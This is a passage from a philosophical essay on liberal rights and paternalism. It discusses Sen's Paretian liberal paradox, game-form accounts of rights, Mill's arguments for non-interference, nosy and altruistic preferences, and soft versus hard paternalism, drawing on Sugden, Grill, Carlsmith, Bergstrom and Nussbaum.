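Now suppose that both are bold, and each aims for the best possible result. Ana still wears white, but Ben wears blue and gets his first choice. Their preferences and the available outcomes haven't changed, but the result is different because they handled their uncertainty differently this time. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, conclude that a rule that bases society's choice only on the available outcomes and people's preferences over them is a poor way to describe such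 rights.

A defender of Sen could blame Ben's ignorance, but more information doesn't guarantee him the outcome he wants. If he had seen Ana's white shirt, he would have put on his blue one. But if Ana can see his shirt too, one of them will always want to change, as in Gibbard's cycle with walls.

Pattanaik and Xu find that the example does fit a weaker version of Sen's condition, in which Ben's preference between two outcomes is decisive only when no others are available. If Ana owns nothing but a white shirt and Ben knows it, he does choose between (white, white) and (white, blue) when he gets dressed. Sen's condition goes further, because an outcome that Ben rejects in this case must stay rejected when Ana has a blue shirt too. That is a sensible requirement for one person choosing from a list. Someone who chooses chicken over fish shouldn't switch to fish just because the kitchen also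 has beef. But we can't expect the combined result of several people's separate choices to be this consistent.

The weaker condition no longer conflicts with the Pareto principle, but it gives Prude and Lewd very little protection. They have four outcomes available, so the condition doesn't apply, and a planner could assign the book to Prude without violating it.

### What a table of actions leaves out

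A game form contains no preferences, so it also contains no motives, which Pattanaik and Xu think is a serious gap. Suppose a woman becomes a Muslim and her employer fires her. Her right to practise her religion forbids the employer to fire her *because* she is a Muslim, but not for unrelated reasons. If the game form permits the employer to fire her, it gives her too little protection, and if it leaves that action out, the employer can't fire her even for reasons unrelated to her religion.

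The same problem arises with the right to criticize the government. That right would give little protection if officials could punish people for using it, and whether they are punishing someone depends on why they act. Even if a more detailed rule permitted dismissal only when the employer could document a different reason, a court would still have to judge motive, because it would have to decide whether the documented reason was the real one.

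Other rights are independent of motive. The police may not arrest you without a proper warrant, whatever their reason. But this right limits what the police may do to you and doesn't give you anything to choose, so "a right protects a choice" describes freedom of dress better than it describes freedom from arbitrary arrest.

Game forms can also contain too much detail. McQuillin and Sugden consider two people haggling over a price. Intuitively, they have a right to trade if both agree and not otherwise. But a game form has to specify every offer, counteroffer and message that either can send, even though many different ways of haggling respect the same right. This is inconvenient for theorists, but unlike the problem about motives, it doesn't count against the idea that rights concern actions.

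### Sen's reply that outcomes matter

Sen defended his approach in 1983 with the case of an unconscious patient, which Pettit discusses in *Capability and Freedom* (2001). The doctors think the patient is less likely to recover without a certain treatment, but they withhold it because the patient would refuse it. The patient isn't choosing anything at the time, yet Sen held that the doctors' restraint serves the patient's liberty. "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate," he wrote. We also have to compare what happens with what the person would have chosen.

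Sugden argued in 1985 that this defence of the theorem doesn't work. The procedural approach can deal with a patient who left a written refusal, because writing it was an action and the rules can forbid doctors to ignore it. A patient who left no instructions, but whose family and habits make her wishes plain, is a harder case because she has not used any power that the rules gave her. A proceduralist can say that the doctors should respect her wishes for some reason other than her liberty. But if the doctors know what she would have chosen and do the opposite, it seems natural to say that they have taken a decision away from her.

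Pettit agrees with Sen here, but adds that it isn't enough for people to get what they prefer. If the doctors withhold the treatment only because the hospital has run out of it, the patient gets what she wanted by luck. For her to be free in the matter, they must withhold it because she would refuse it. Pettit allows many ways of arranging this. The people acting for her might follow her past instructions, or rely on their own guesses under threat of dismissal if they guess badly.

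Even if Sen is right about the patient, the shirt example still holds. Ben is awake and dresses himself, and he fails to get the outcome he prefers only because Ana is free to choose too. One can accept that liberty sometimes depends on whether others do what we would have chosen and still deny that exercising a right must always produce the outcome its owner prefers.

Sen made a different point in 1992, in reply to Gaertner and colleagues. They had asked how a society should decide which actions to permit, and Sen thought their approach depended on the answer. Rules that require Lewd to leave her copy shut can also be written as a game form. McQuillin and Sugden likewise call an action "legitimate" if it conforms to the rules, whether or not the rules are just.

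Consequences surely matter in choosing the rules. If we want to protect people from other people's cigarette smoke, we could let anyone ask a smoker to stop. That might work between adults on a park bench, but it wouldn't help a baby in a pram. A ban on smoking near prams would protect the baby better. To compare these two rules, we have to ask who ends up breathing smoke under each. But then we are judging rules by their usual results, which ties rights to outcomes more loosely than Sen's theorem does.

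### When free choices leave everyone worse off

The procedural approach removes the contradiction in Sen's theorem, but it doesn't give Prude and Lewd what they want. If each cares more about the other's reading than about their own, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Only Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that only Prude read it.

The economists who developed game forms didn't claim to have solved this problem, and Pattanaik was among those who argued that it persists. The cycle is gone because nobody is trying to rank the outcomes, but two people still act within their rights and reach an outcome they both like less than another. Unless they can bind themselves by a contract, we have to accept that result or take away somebody's choice. Nozick would accept it. Someone who thinks a good society should never end up with an outcome that everyone likes less than another still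 faces much the same dilemma.

### A principle of non-interference

Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani tried to express Mill's ideal of leaving people alone without listing which matters are personal. Their principle, in *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (2013), applies to how society ranks outcomes by how well off people are. Roughly, if a change affects only Ana, and makes her better off in both of two outcomes or worse off in both, society shouldn't respond by switching its preference to the outcome she likes less.

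Suppose society ranks two policies by adding up Ana's and Ben's welfare. Ana then has an accident that makes her worse off under either policy, without affecting Ben.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | Ana 6, Ben 4 (total 10) | Ana 3, Ben 6 (total 9) |
| After the accident | Ana 2, Ben 4 (total 6) | Ana 1, Ben 6 (total 7) |

Society switches from X to Y, although Ana still prefers X. The accident has already made her worse off, and now she also loses the policy she wanted, which the principle forbids.

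Mariotti and Veneziani proved that any ranking that fully satisfies this demand, along with the weak Pareto principle, must have a dictator, even though the demand looks modest. With two people, we can see roughly why. Suppose society sides with Ana in one case where she and Ben disagree. A change in Ana's welfare can't move society to Ben's side, since that would penalize her. A change in Ben's welfare can't do so either, because reversing the change would then turn society against Ben, which would penalize him. So, ties aside, society must side with Ana whenever the two disagree.

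The argument depends on applying the principle to gains as well as losses, because reversing a loss is a gain. If we protect people only when they have become worse off, the second half of the argument fails. A ranking that favours whoever is worst off satisfies this restricted version. In the example, it ranks X higher both before and after the accident, because the lowest figure is higher under X. Mariotti and Veneziani confirm that some restricted versions are compatible with standard rankings.

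*The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (2017) returns to the general principle and treats its conflict with unanimity as raising important issues for liberal approaches. But a liberal has good reason to reject the general principle, because it applies whatever the two policies are about. Even if X and Y differ only in the colour of Ben's walls, it stops society from switching to the colour Ben prefers when Ana's fortunes change. A liberal would have left that decision to Ben from the start, so the theorem doesn't show that leaving people alone in their own spheres requires a dictator.

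### Freedom that doesn't depend on luck or favour

Unlike Nozick's, Pettit's account of freedom ties rights more closely to preferences. You are free to choose between A and B only if your preference would settle the matter whichever you preferred. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Your preference must also settle the matter without depending on anyone's goodwill, or people with a cruel master could become free by learning to enjoy flattering him. Pettit thinks Sen's own reasoning supports this second requirement, although Sen didn't state it.

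These two requirements show why republican freedom runs into Sen's paradox, as List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*. If Prude's preference about his own reading must be decisive whatever it is and whatever Lewd wants, it must be decisive even when the two have the awkward orderings in Sen's example. The same is true of Lewd's preference about her own reading. With the Pareto principle added, the three rankings form a cycle again.

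A republican might reply that following a unanimous preference doesn't put anyone in another person's power. If a planner gives Prude the book because he and Lewd both prefer the swap, Prude can stop the planner by changing his mind. This seems a fair answer to the worry about masters. But Prude's preference for leaving the book unread still isn't decisive, since he can stop the planner only by giving up his separate preference about Lewd. A republican who accepts this is accepting a weaker kind of freedom than Pettit described.

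### Unanimity about the rules

The political theorist Jonathan Riley proposes a Millian answer that keeps the Pareto principle but limits where it applies. People use it to select the best code of justice and rights, and they can use it again for choices that comply with the code. They may not use it to override the code in a particular case. If the best code lets everyone decide what to read, society may not assign Prude the book, even though he and Lewd both prefer the swap.

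Riley also distinguishes a right from the direction in which someone exercises it. Prude's claim that others not interfere with his reading is the same whether he opens the book or leaves it shut. The two are hard to separate in Sen's condition, which requires society to rank the outcomes in whichever direction Prude prefers. On Riley's account, society recognizes the claim and leaves the direction to Prude.

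But people can have nosy preferences about codes too. If Prude and Lewd were the whole society and the code covered only this book, they would both prefer a code that made Prude read it and forbade Lewd to. The Pareto principle would then select that code, and the same conflict would arise over the choice of code.

Riley's answer is more convincing for a large society whose code has to last. Such a code covers every book and many readers, including people not yet born. Prude might like a rule that controls Lewd's reading, but the same rule would put his own reading under the control of people whose tastes he can't predict. Many of those people would object to it too, so a restrictive code is unlikely to have unanimous support. But a liberal code may not have unanimous support either, since a confident censor could expect to do the controlling. In that case, the Pareto principle doesn't rank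 either code above the other, and Riley needs Mill's other arguments for liberty to show that the liberal code is better.

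## The case for helping people as they ask

A code of rights has to suit a whole society, but someone helping one other person can ask her what she wants. If a friend with a broken leg asks you to bring her detective novels, you would need a reason to bring a book of exercises instead. Several arguments support this presumption in favour of liberal assistance, but they don't all support following the same kind of wish.

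### Knowing one's own life

Mill thought that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and has the greatest interest in how their life goes. Outsiders who overrule them have to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the case. For example, exercises may help most people with broken legs, but your friend knows that she did hers this morning and is now bored.

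*Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics* (Qizilbash, 2021) finds the same idea in modern economics. Arrow, for example, assumed that each person has more information than others about their own production and consumption. If so, people's own preferences are the most reliable guide to their interests, and there is a strong presumption against coercing them for their own good.

Sunstein replies that whether people know better than officials do is largely an empirical question. He and Thaler point to research suggesting that people make predictable mistakes, such as sticking with whatever option they already have. But they count a choice as a mistake if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and perfect self-control. Qizilbash objects that no one has preferences formed under those conditions, so it is hard to tell whether a nudge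 has brought anyone closer to them. This is a problem for people who want to correct others' choices, but it doesn't show that the choices were good.

The argument from knowledge is also stronger for some wishes than for others. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that people choose better between ice cream flavours than between financial plans. Your friend knows best whether her leg hurts, but a pharmacist probably knows more about which tablet will help. If she asks for the wrong tablet, her knowledge of her own life is a reason to relieve her pain, but only a weak reason to buy the tablet she named.

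### Choosing as part of a good life

Another of Mill's arguments applies even when the helper knows better. He accepted that other people's customs are evidence of what their experience has taught them, but gave three reasons not to simply copy them. Their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be correct in general but wrong for you. And even if a custom suits you, following it only because it is the custom gives you no practice in judging or wanting things for yourself.

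Mill observed that a man can't get a coat that fits unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and asked whether it could be easier to fit him with a life. He thought that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, their own way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself.

Mill thought you may give someone advice, and even press it on them, as long as they remain the "final judge". If you think badly of how someone lives, you may also choose to do favours for other people instead. So his argument is a stronger case against constraining people than for doing what they ask. Refusing to buy cigarettes for a friend doesn't constrain her, since she can still buy them herself.

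In *External Assistance to Autonomy*, Ellerman (2025) describes two ways help can weaken people's control over their lives. Helpers *override* a person's will when they use instructions, rewards and penalties to push that person to follow the helpers' plan. They *undercut* it when their aid removes the person's reasons to help themselves and becomes a reward for staying in need.

A helper can undermine people's ability to help themselves while doing exactly what they ask. If you fill in a friend's tax return every year at her request, she may never learn to do it. Mill, whom Ellerman quotes, approved of assistance only if it didn't take the place of a person's "own labour, skill, and prudence". If you applied this test strictly, you would sometimes have to refuse. But nobody has to learn every skill, and your friend may have better uses for her time. The worry is more serious when aid continues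 for decades and a whole community comes to depend on it.

### Respecting choices and preferences

Both of Mill's arguments appeal to how well people's lives go. In *Respect for what?*, Grill separates this kind of care from respect, which concerns a person's will. It isn't always clear what someone's will is, since their choices and preferences can differ. Grill argues that both deserve respect, and that neither matters only because of the other.

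To show that choices matter, Grill imagines picking one of two identical hummus wraps in a cafeteria. He is indifferent between them, so he is no worse off if a colleague swaps his wrap for the other one, but he still thinks the swap is disrespectful. The reason might be that people prefer others not to interfere with them. Grill answers that the swap would still show some disrespect if he didn't mind it, though less. This is debatable, because if he really doesn't mind, it is hard to say what the colleague has failed to respect.

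Grill's case for preferences involves a guest who has come on a hike without outdoor clothes. She always prefers fashionable jackets to windproof ones, even when hiking. Her hosts have a spare jacket of each kind, and she thinks it is up to them which one to lend her. Grill thinks they have some reason to lend her the fashionable one, although she has made no choice and would be warmer in the other.

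When preferences conflict, Grill would weigh them by what the person would sacrifice to satisfy each one. If you would pay $5 to eat your cake and $7 to keep it, your preferences on balance favour keeping it, by $2. He applies this to a case of Mill's in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill said that stopping him doesn't really infringe his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Grill objects that the man has chosen to cross and probably prefers to. But the man prefers much more strongly not to fall in, so respect for his preferences favours stopping him.

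Suppose instead that the man is crossing to save his family and would gladly risk his life for them, but they can no longer be saved. His strongest preference favours crossing, yet it seems callous to let him go. Grill therefore gives extra weight to what he calls *true preferences*. To find them, we remove preferences, as few and as weak as possible, until the rest could all be satisfied together in the world as it is. The wish to save the family is removed because nothing can satisfy it, and the wish to survive remains.

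A true preference differs slightly from an informed preference. Grill's method only removes wishes a person already has, whereas full information might give her new ones. His method therefore stays closer to the person's actual wishes, but it can keep one that depends on a false belief, such as wanting to stay indoors because she wrongly believes there is a storm.

A request for help is a choice, so on Grill's account it has a claim to respect, and it is usually good evidence of what the person prefers. When someone's choice and preference differ, the helper's role can matter. Suppose a woman would order a salad for her health, although she would enjoy a steak more. Grill suggests that you should perhaps order the salad if you are acting as her proxy, but that you might order the steak if you are treating her to dinner and making all the arrangements. His account gives helpers a reason to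 do as people ask, but he offers no formula for balancing choices against preferences, so it doesn't settle how strong that reason is.

### Giving people opportunities

Sugden accepts the evidence that people's preferences are often unstable and depend on how a choice is presented. He concludes that we should stop measuring how well off people are by whether their preferences are satisfied. As Qizilbash explains, Sugden proposes to measure opportunity instead, meaning a person's chances to satisfy whatever preferences she has now or may come to have. Sunstein and Thaler advise a planner who steers people toward better choices, while Sugden advises the people themselves and leaves each of them to judge what counts as a benefit.

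Sugden writes about markets and public policy, but his view also applies naturally to one person helping another. You could give your friend £20 instead of guessing which novels she would like, and you wouldn't need to know whether her tastes are consistent. Trials of cash aid can test how well people use such help, but Sugden's argument doesn't depend on their using it well.

Sugden also thinks people more naturally identify with the self that buys and sells than with the self that makes plans. Grill replies that only a self that reflects on its own life could declare this. Since that self knows that many of its choices are mistakes, he sees no reason for it to favor all of them over its preferences.

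More options can also make it harder to choose. Someone choosing from 200 pension funds may feel less in control than someone with five, because the good ones are difficult to find. Sen separates the opportunities a person has from her control over the process of choosing, and thinks both matter to freedom. People sometimes ask for fewer options. If a gambler asks you to look after his bank card, you can't both do as he asks and leave him as many options as possible.

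### Carlsmith's dilemma

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to help others for their own sake. One approach is to promote their welfare according to some theory of what is good for people, such as pleasure or friendship. The other is to satisfy all the preferences they would have on reflection, whatever those are about.

To show what is wrong with the first approach, he imagines that you can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise by 5 percent the chance that humanity will one day create a Utopia, which he will never see. He asks you to raise the chance of Utopia. On most theories of welfare, the cruise is better for him, because he would enjoy it and would never experience the Utopia. But if you send him on the cruise for his sake, he will be furious, and further reflection would not change his mind.

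He also imagines a helper who can give five units of pleasure to each of two people, or nine units to one and none to the other. The first person wants the nine, and the second mostly wants the first to have them. A helper who aims at the most pleasure gives them five each, for a total of ten. Both are annoyed, and only the helper prefers the result.

If there are objective facts about what is good for people, helpers can say they are following those facts and not their own tastes. Carlsmith thinks the problem is worse for those who believe values depend on people's attitudes. Suppose a boy wants an Xbox and his grandmother wants him to have a guide to wildflowers. On this view, neither is objectively right about what would be good for him, and the grandmother gets her way because she is paying.

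The second approach avoids imposing the helper's will, but it requires helping with strange projects. Carlsmith is happy to put an extra tennis ball in a distant box for someone who cares deeply that the number of balls be even. But if enough beings in other star systems want only paperclips, this approach implies that you should build paperclip factories instead of saving lives, even though the beings will never know. And if enough distant sadists want somebody to suffer in a remote patch of desert, their combined wishes eventually outweigh the victim's. You could refuse to count the sadists' wishes, but then you would be deciding which wishes deserve help, which this approach was meant to avoid.

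Carlsmith thinks imposing one's will to some extent is the lesser evil, but he would still lean heavily toward giving the boy his Xbox. If people don't want what a helper offers, he suggests the helper concentrate on others who do. This seems sensible, and it is easier for someone helping a friend than for someone trying to be impartial toward everybody. A friend can decline to help with a project she finds pointless without a complete theory of welfare.

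The sadists' wish can come true only if someone else suffers, whereas Carlsmith's wish about Utopia can come true without overriding anybody, at least if the people living there are glad to be. Both wishes are about other people's lives, so that similarity doesn't explain why the sadists' wish seems so much worse.

### When the wish is about someone else

Suppose a helper can either buy Ana a bicycle or get her brother Ben's online gambling account blocked. Ana values the bicycle at 4 and Ben not gambling at 6. Ben values gambling at 5. All three values are on a single scale, which is a bigger assumption than the payoffs for Prude and Lewd required.

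Ana asks the helper to block the account, since she values that more than the bicycle. Whether the helper should agree depends on whose wishes count, and which ones:

| What the helper counts | Bicycle | Blocking the account | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana's wishes | 4 | 6 | Block |
| Everyone's wishes | 4 | 6 − 5 = 1 | Bicycle |
| Everyone's wishes, if Ana values Ben's not gambling at 10 | 4 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Block |
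| Only non-nosy wishes | 4 | −5 | Bicycle |

Counting everyone's wishes protects Ben only if the total value others place on his not gambling is below 9. Ana's value is 6, so he would lose that protection if an aunt and an uncle each added 2. If the helper filters out nosy wishes, blocking the account scores −5 however many relatives disapprove of his gambling.

Doing as Ana asks is therefore liberal assistance to her but illiberal toward Ben. The arguments for following people's wishes don't support it. Ana knows how much she would like a bicycle, but Ben knows better than she does what gambling is like for him. If choosing is part of a good life, Ben loses something good when his account is blocked. Respect for Ana's will gives the helper some reason to do as she asks, but Ben has a will too, and the account is his.

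Mill considered the objection that society should suppress gambling because long experience has shown it to be bad. He replied that people should answer for breaking their duties, not for the habit that led them to it. If Ben gambles away money he owes Ana, he has wronged her, but he would have wronged her just as much by investing it prudently. Her wish to get the money back isn't nosy. Mill also thought that a man whose bad habits grieve his family deserves reproach for his unkindness. So Ana may reproach Ben, but her grief alone doesn't entitle her to have his account blocked.

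A helper can also assist Ana with her nosy wish without overriding Ben, for example by driving her to his house to plead with him or by helping her write him a letter. Ben may find this annoying, but he still decides. If he asks for the block himself, the helper can do what both of them want.

### Two kinds of altruist

Ana may want Ben to stop gambling because she loves him. Welfare economists distinguish two forms of such concern. A *pure altruist* wants other people to be well off by their own standards. A *paternalistic altruist* wants them to have particular things, such as safety or sobriety, whether or not they would choose them. Both have nosy preferences, but a pure altruist would want Ben to gamble if he wanted to, all things considered. Ana is a paternalistic altruist, since she wants him to stop even though he values gambling.

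The distinction matters when a government asks people what they would pay for a public project and compares the total with the cost. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who live together but keep separate budgets. They can pay an extra $250 a month for a larger flat with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 more for the other person to have theirs. Their private values total $200, less than the extra rent, but including the altruistic values raises the total to $300.

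Suppose they take the flat and split the extra rent. Each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, and so loses $25. If they are pure altruists who care half as much about each other's gains and losses as about their own, the other's loss is as bad for each of them as losing another $12.50. Both are worse off, although the benefits seemed to exceed the cost.

The total of $300 was misleading because it included Alice's pleasure at Bob's having a lounge but not her regret at his paying more rent. If we count Alice's and Bob's concern for each other in both the benefits and the costs, the benefits are $300 and the costs are $375. Both are one and a half times the private figures of $200 and $250, so the costs exceed the benefits whether or not we include their altruism.

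Bergstrom reports a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone.

Bergstrom proves that if everyone is a pure altruist and the private values add up to more than the cost, there is some way of sharing the cost that everybody would prefer to the status quo. The reverse doesn't always hold, because a generous person may welcome a project that costs her more than it is worth to her privately if it does enough for someone else. Under further conditions, including that no transfer of money alone would please everyone, we can still tell from private values whether it would be better to provide slightly more or slightly less of something.

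Now suppose the altruism is paternalistic, so Alice wants Bob to have a lounge but doesn't care what he pays for it, and he feels the same about her study. Each pays $125 and gets $150 worth of what they want, so both are $25 better off in their own view. The total should include the value each places on the other's room, because regret about the other's rent no longer offsets it.

Governments face this question when they decide how much to spend on saving lives. *The Value of Human Life* criticizes agencies for ignoring what people would pay to reduce risks to others. One defence of the agencies is that counting this altruism would lower welfare by making people pay too much for safety. The paper objects that this overlooks people who care specifically about others' safety. According to Bergstrom, the economist Michael Jones-Lee showed that when people are altruistic in this way, the right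 figure lies between the private values and the full altruistic ones. But researchers have to find out which kind of altruist each survey respondent is, because someone who would pay for her neighbour's safety may also mind if the neighbour has to give up a holiday to pay for it.

So if we count every preference, Alice's concern for what Bob wants doesn't affect whether they should take the flat, but a concern that disregards his costs can. The first kind makes no difference because it rises and falls with Bob's own gains and losses, not because it is less admirable. A helper who filters out nosy preferences would ignore both kinds and advise Alice and Bob against the flat. If they are paternalistic altruists, this advice recreates Sen's conflict, because both would prefer to take the flat.

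## The case for overriding what people ask for

If a friend asks for cigarettes and you bring nicotine patches, you are acting on a nosy preference. Your preference may be kind, but so was Chloe's when she wanted Ana to avoid pink walls, and that didn't entitle her to a say in the matter. Saying that patches are better for your friend isn't enough to justify the swap either, since Ben can say that white walls are better for Ana.

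To justify overriding your friend, you need a fact about her that weakens the usual reasons for doing as people ask, such as that they know their own lives. She may not be choosing freely, she may have misunderstood something, or she might want something different if she were better informed. She may have stopped wanting things because she could never get them, or she may come to regret her choice. She can dispute any of these with evidence, which she can't do if you just want her to stop smoking. Harm to other people is a separate matter, since it gives them claims of their own.

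### Choices that aren't voluntary

The best case for overriding an involuntary choice is Mill's example of a man about to cross a bridge without knowing that its planks are rotten. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's view into a general position called *soft paternalism*. As Begon explains in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, a soft paternalist leaves adults' voluntary choices alone, however much they harm themselves, but will protect people from harming themselves involuntarily. Feinberg counted a choice as less than fully voluntary if the chooser is coerced, lacks relevant facts, is in a disturbed emotional state, reasons badly or hasn't thought carefully. He held that a choice made in ignorance may be as alien to us as somebody else's choice.

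*Hard paternalism* also allows interference with voluntary choices, for the chooser's own good. In *Paternalism Revisited*, Engelen (2018) describes a second meaning of the two terms. Economists often call an intervention soft if people can easily avoid it, like a default that they can change by ticking a box, and hard if they can't easily avoid it, like a heavy tax. Feinberg's meaning is the relevant one here because the question is whether a choice is voluntary.

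Some critics think soft paternalism allows too much interference. Few choices meet all of Feinberg's conditions for voluntariness, so he treated it as a matter of degree. Someone then has to decide how voluntary a choice must be, and Begon warns that whoever decides may set a higher standard for groups they already distrust. Soft paternalists can also justify stopping people just to check that their choice is voluntary, or banning a dangerous activity altogether because many people take it up thoughtlessly. Some people also like to act on impulse, and the philosopher Richard Arneson points out that a dislike of careful deliberation can be one of a person's settled values. A woman who buys a motorcycle after ten minutes' thought may have made every decision that way.

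A soft paternalist can answer most of this by interfering only briefly. You stop the man, tell him about the planks and let him go. The philosopher Steven Wall suggests a more general solution, in which a person's right over a choice grows stronger as the choice becomes more autonomous. This avoids an all-or-nothing rule, though someone must still decide when a choice is autonomous enough for the strongest protection.

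Suppose the man answers that he knows about the planks and wants to cross anyway. A soft paternalist has to let him cross, and other critics think soft paternalism allows too little interference. Many people who resent paternalism also think the state should require seatbelts and ban the sale of heroin. Even Mill and Feinberg wouldn't let people sell themselves into slavery. The philosopher Danny Scoccia argues that only hard paternalism can justify the paternalistic policies that seem right to us.

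Julian Le Grand and Bill New, whose book *Government Paternalism* Engelen reviews, defend such policies by weighing autonomy against well-being. A seatbelt takes a second to fasten and can save a life. That is a reasonable argument for a law, but it now depends on the lawmaker's view of how much safety is worth compared with control, rather than on any defect in the motorist's choice, and a motorist may sincerely disagree with that view. Ben could make the same argument about Ana's walls, and a hard paternalist could only reply that the benefit is too small.

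### What a better-informed person would want

Someone can choose calmly and freely and still choose badly by her own standards. Thaler and Sunstein give the example of a person choosing among many prescription drug plans. With unlimited time she might compare them all, but in practice she guesses. A default that puts her in the plan she would have picked with more time gives her what she wanted, and she can still opt out.

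Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) thinks this standard works in many cases, including those in which people agree that they have problems with self-control. In harder cases, he suggests examining people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people usually pick when they choose actively.

Le Grand and New set a similar limit. They favour *means paternalism*, which corrects people's mistakes about how to reach their goals but leaves the goals alone. If the man at the bridge wants to reach the other side alive, he has chosen a bad means, and a means paternalist would stop him. If he wants to kill himself, only an *ends paternalist* would stop him. Le Grand and New argue that we can use logic as an objective standard for detecting bad reasoning, but that no experiment can show that somebody has the wrong goals.

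Engelen doubts that we can separate means from ends so neatly. Suppose he is too lazy to get out of bed for a job interview. Staying in bed is a goal that competes with getting the job, not a mistaken means to it, and he would be grateful to anyone who dragged him out. He would therefore accept a limited form of ends paternalism, in which a person's goals may be corrected to fit her more fundamental ones. Sunstein admits that a lot depends on how we describe a goal. If we describe someone's goal as having her life go well, even the most ambitious interference can pass as a correction of means.

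#### Whether there is a true preference to find

All these proposals assume that if we remove the mistakes from someone's choices, a preference will remain. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that often there may be none. They cite an experiment in which students who had to choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could then sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. It seems irrational for the framing to make such a difference, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

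In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than when choosing after lunch. More information wouldn't settle which choice was right, since people already know what apples and Mars bars are like. Infante and colleagues conclude that economists who want to purify preferences imagine an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, without explaining how this agent thinks.

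*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without such an agent. It relies on *structural* rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and not how she reasons. But there can be more than one way to make attitudes fit. Consider two choices that Infante and colleagues take from a well-known puzzle in decision theory:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
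- An 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million.

Many people take the certain money in the first case and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination. In each case, the two options differ only in what they offer for the same 11 percent of the probability, so a consistent person would take the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. The theory doesn't determine which, so a helper who wanted to correct these choices would have to decide herself.

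A helper may also see a mistake where there isn't one. Ostapiuk (2024), in *Libertarian paternalism and the capability approach*, repeats Sen's example of someone who wants an apple but doesn't take the last one in the basket. Her choices look inconsistent until we learn that she doesn't want to seem greedy.

In some cases, though, the idea of a true preference is harmless. Infante and colleagues accept that when energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, customers want to pay less. The prices alone show that a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. There is no similar way to show whether someone truly prefers an apple or a Mars bar. Sugden (2017), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, accuses Thaler and Sunstein of switching between two readings of "as judged by themselves". The first applies widely but no longer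 works as a rejection of paternalism. The second better supports the claim that people want what they choose after a nudge, but it applies to far fewer cases.

Thaler and Sunstein can answer that someone has to arrange the food in a cafeteria. If customers tend to take whatever is most prominent, they have no settled preferences for the director to follow. This is a good argument for putting the fruit in front, but it doesn't justify overriding anyone, since a customer without a settled preference hasn't asked for anything yet. The director would need a different argument to give an apple to a customer who asks for a Mars bar.

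### Wishes shaped by deprivation

A person can know the facts and reason well and still want very little because she has always had very little. Sen described people who are poor, overworked and ill but satisfied, because religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught them to accept their lot. They learn to "take pleasure in small mercies", but he denied that this shows they are doing well. If their preferences have adapted to hardship, a helper who only does what they ask may leave them almost as deprived as before.

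Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. The figures here are from Pomona College teaching notes, which quote the philosopher Martha Nussbaum citing Sen. Among widowers, 45.6 percent ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 percent of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be particularly deprived in health and nutrition, so a relief worker who handed out food according to who complained would have fed the widowers first.

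But the survey recorded how people judged their health, not what they wanted. The widows may have compared themselves with other widows, or thought it improper to complain to a stranger. The Pomona notes add that they may have had other priorities, in which case they weren't mistaken about their needs. The right response depends on the explanation. If the widows were hiding their hunger, someone who gave them more food would be satisfying their wishes, not overriding them.

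Nussbaum holds that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold of ten central *capabilities*, which are real opportunities to do or be certain things. Critics can call this disguised paternalism, since it treats some things as good for people whether or not they want them. She and Sen can reply that nobody has to use a capability, so a woman with enough food may still fast. The problem with this reply, according to Pomona College's notes, is that people whose preferences have been distorted by deprivation will use their freedom to act on those preferences. For example, a widow with plenty of food may keep giving her share to her sons. Perhaps the remedy is to educate children before such preferences form, but then we have to ask who should control their education.

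We could instead set stricter conditions on which desires count. Qizilbash warns in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* that this increases the risk of policies that override people's actual desires. If officials may ignore any wish that poverty has produced, they can ignore much of what poor people say. Begon also warns against assuming without good reason that marginalized people's preferences are merely adaptive. Everyone adapts to some extent, and a short man who has stopped caring about professional basketball isn't confused about what is good for him.

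According to Ostapiuk, Sen would test preferences by public reasoning and count only those that survive it as reasonable. This is better than leaving the decision to one official, but widows who won't complain to an interviewer may not speak up at a public meeting either. A more convincing test, which doesn't require the helper to override anybody, is to provide the missing option and see whether the wish changes.

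### What a later self will think

A man of forty may be glad that his parents made him finish school. His later approval seems to justify their decision better than their own wish that he finish. *Liberal parentalism* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2021) studies when a parent can intervene in a way that leaves a child, in his own view, no worse off at any stage of his life and better off at some stage. The "parent" can also be a government.

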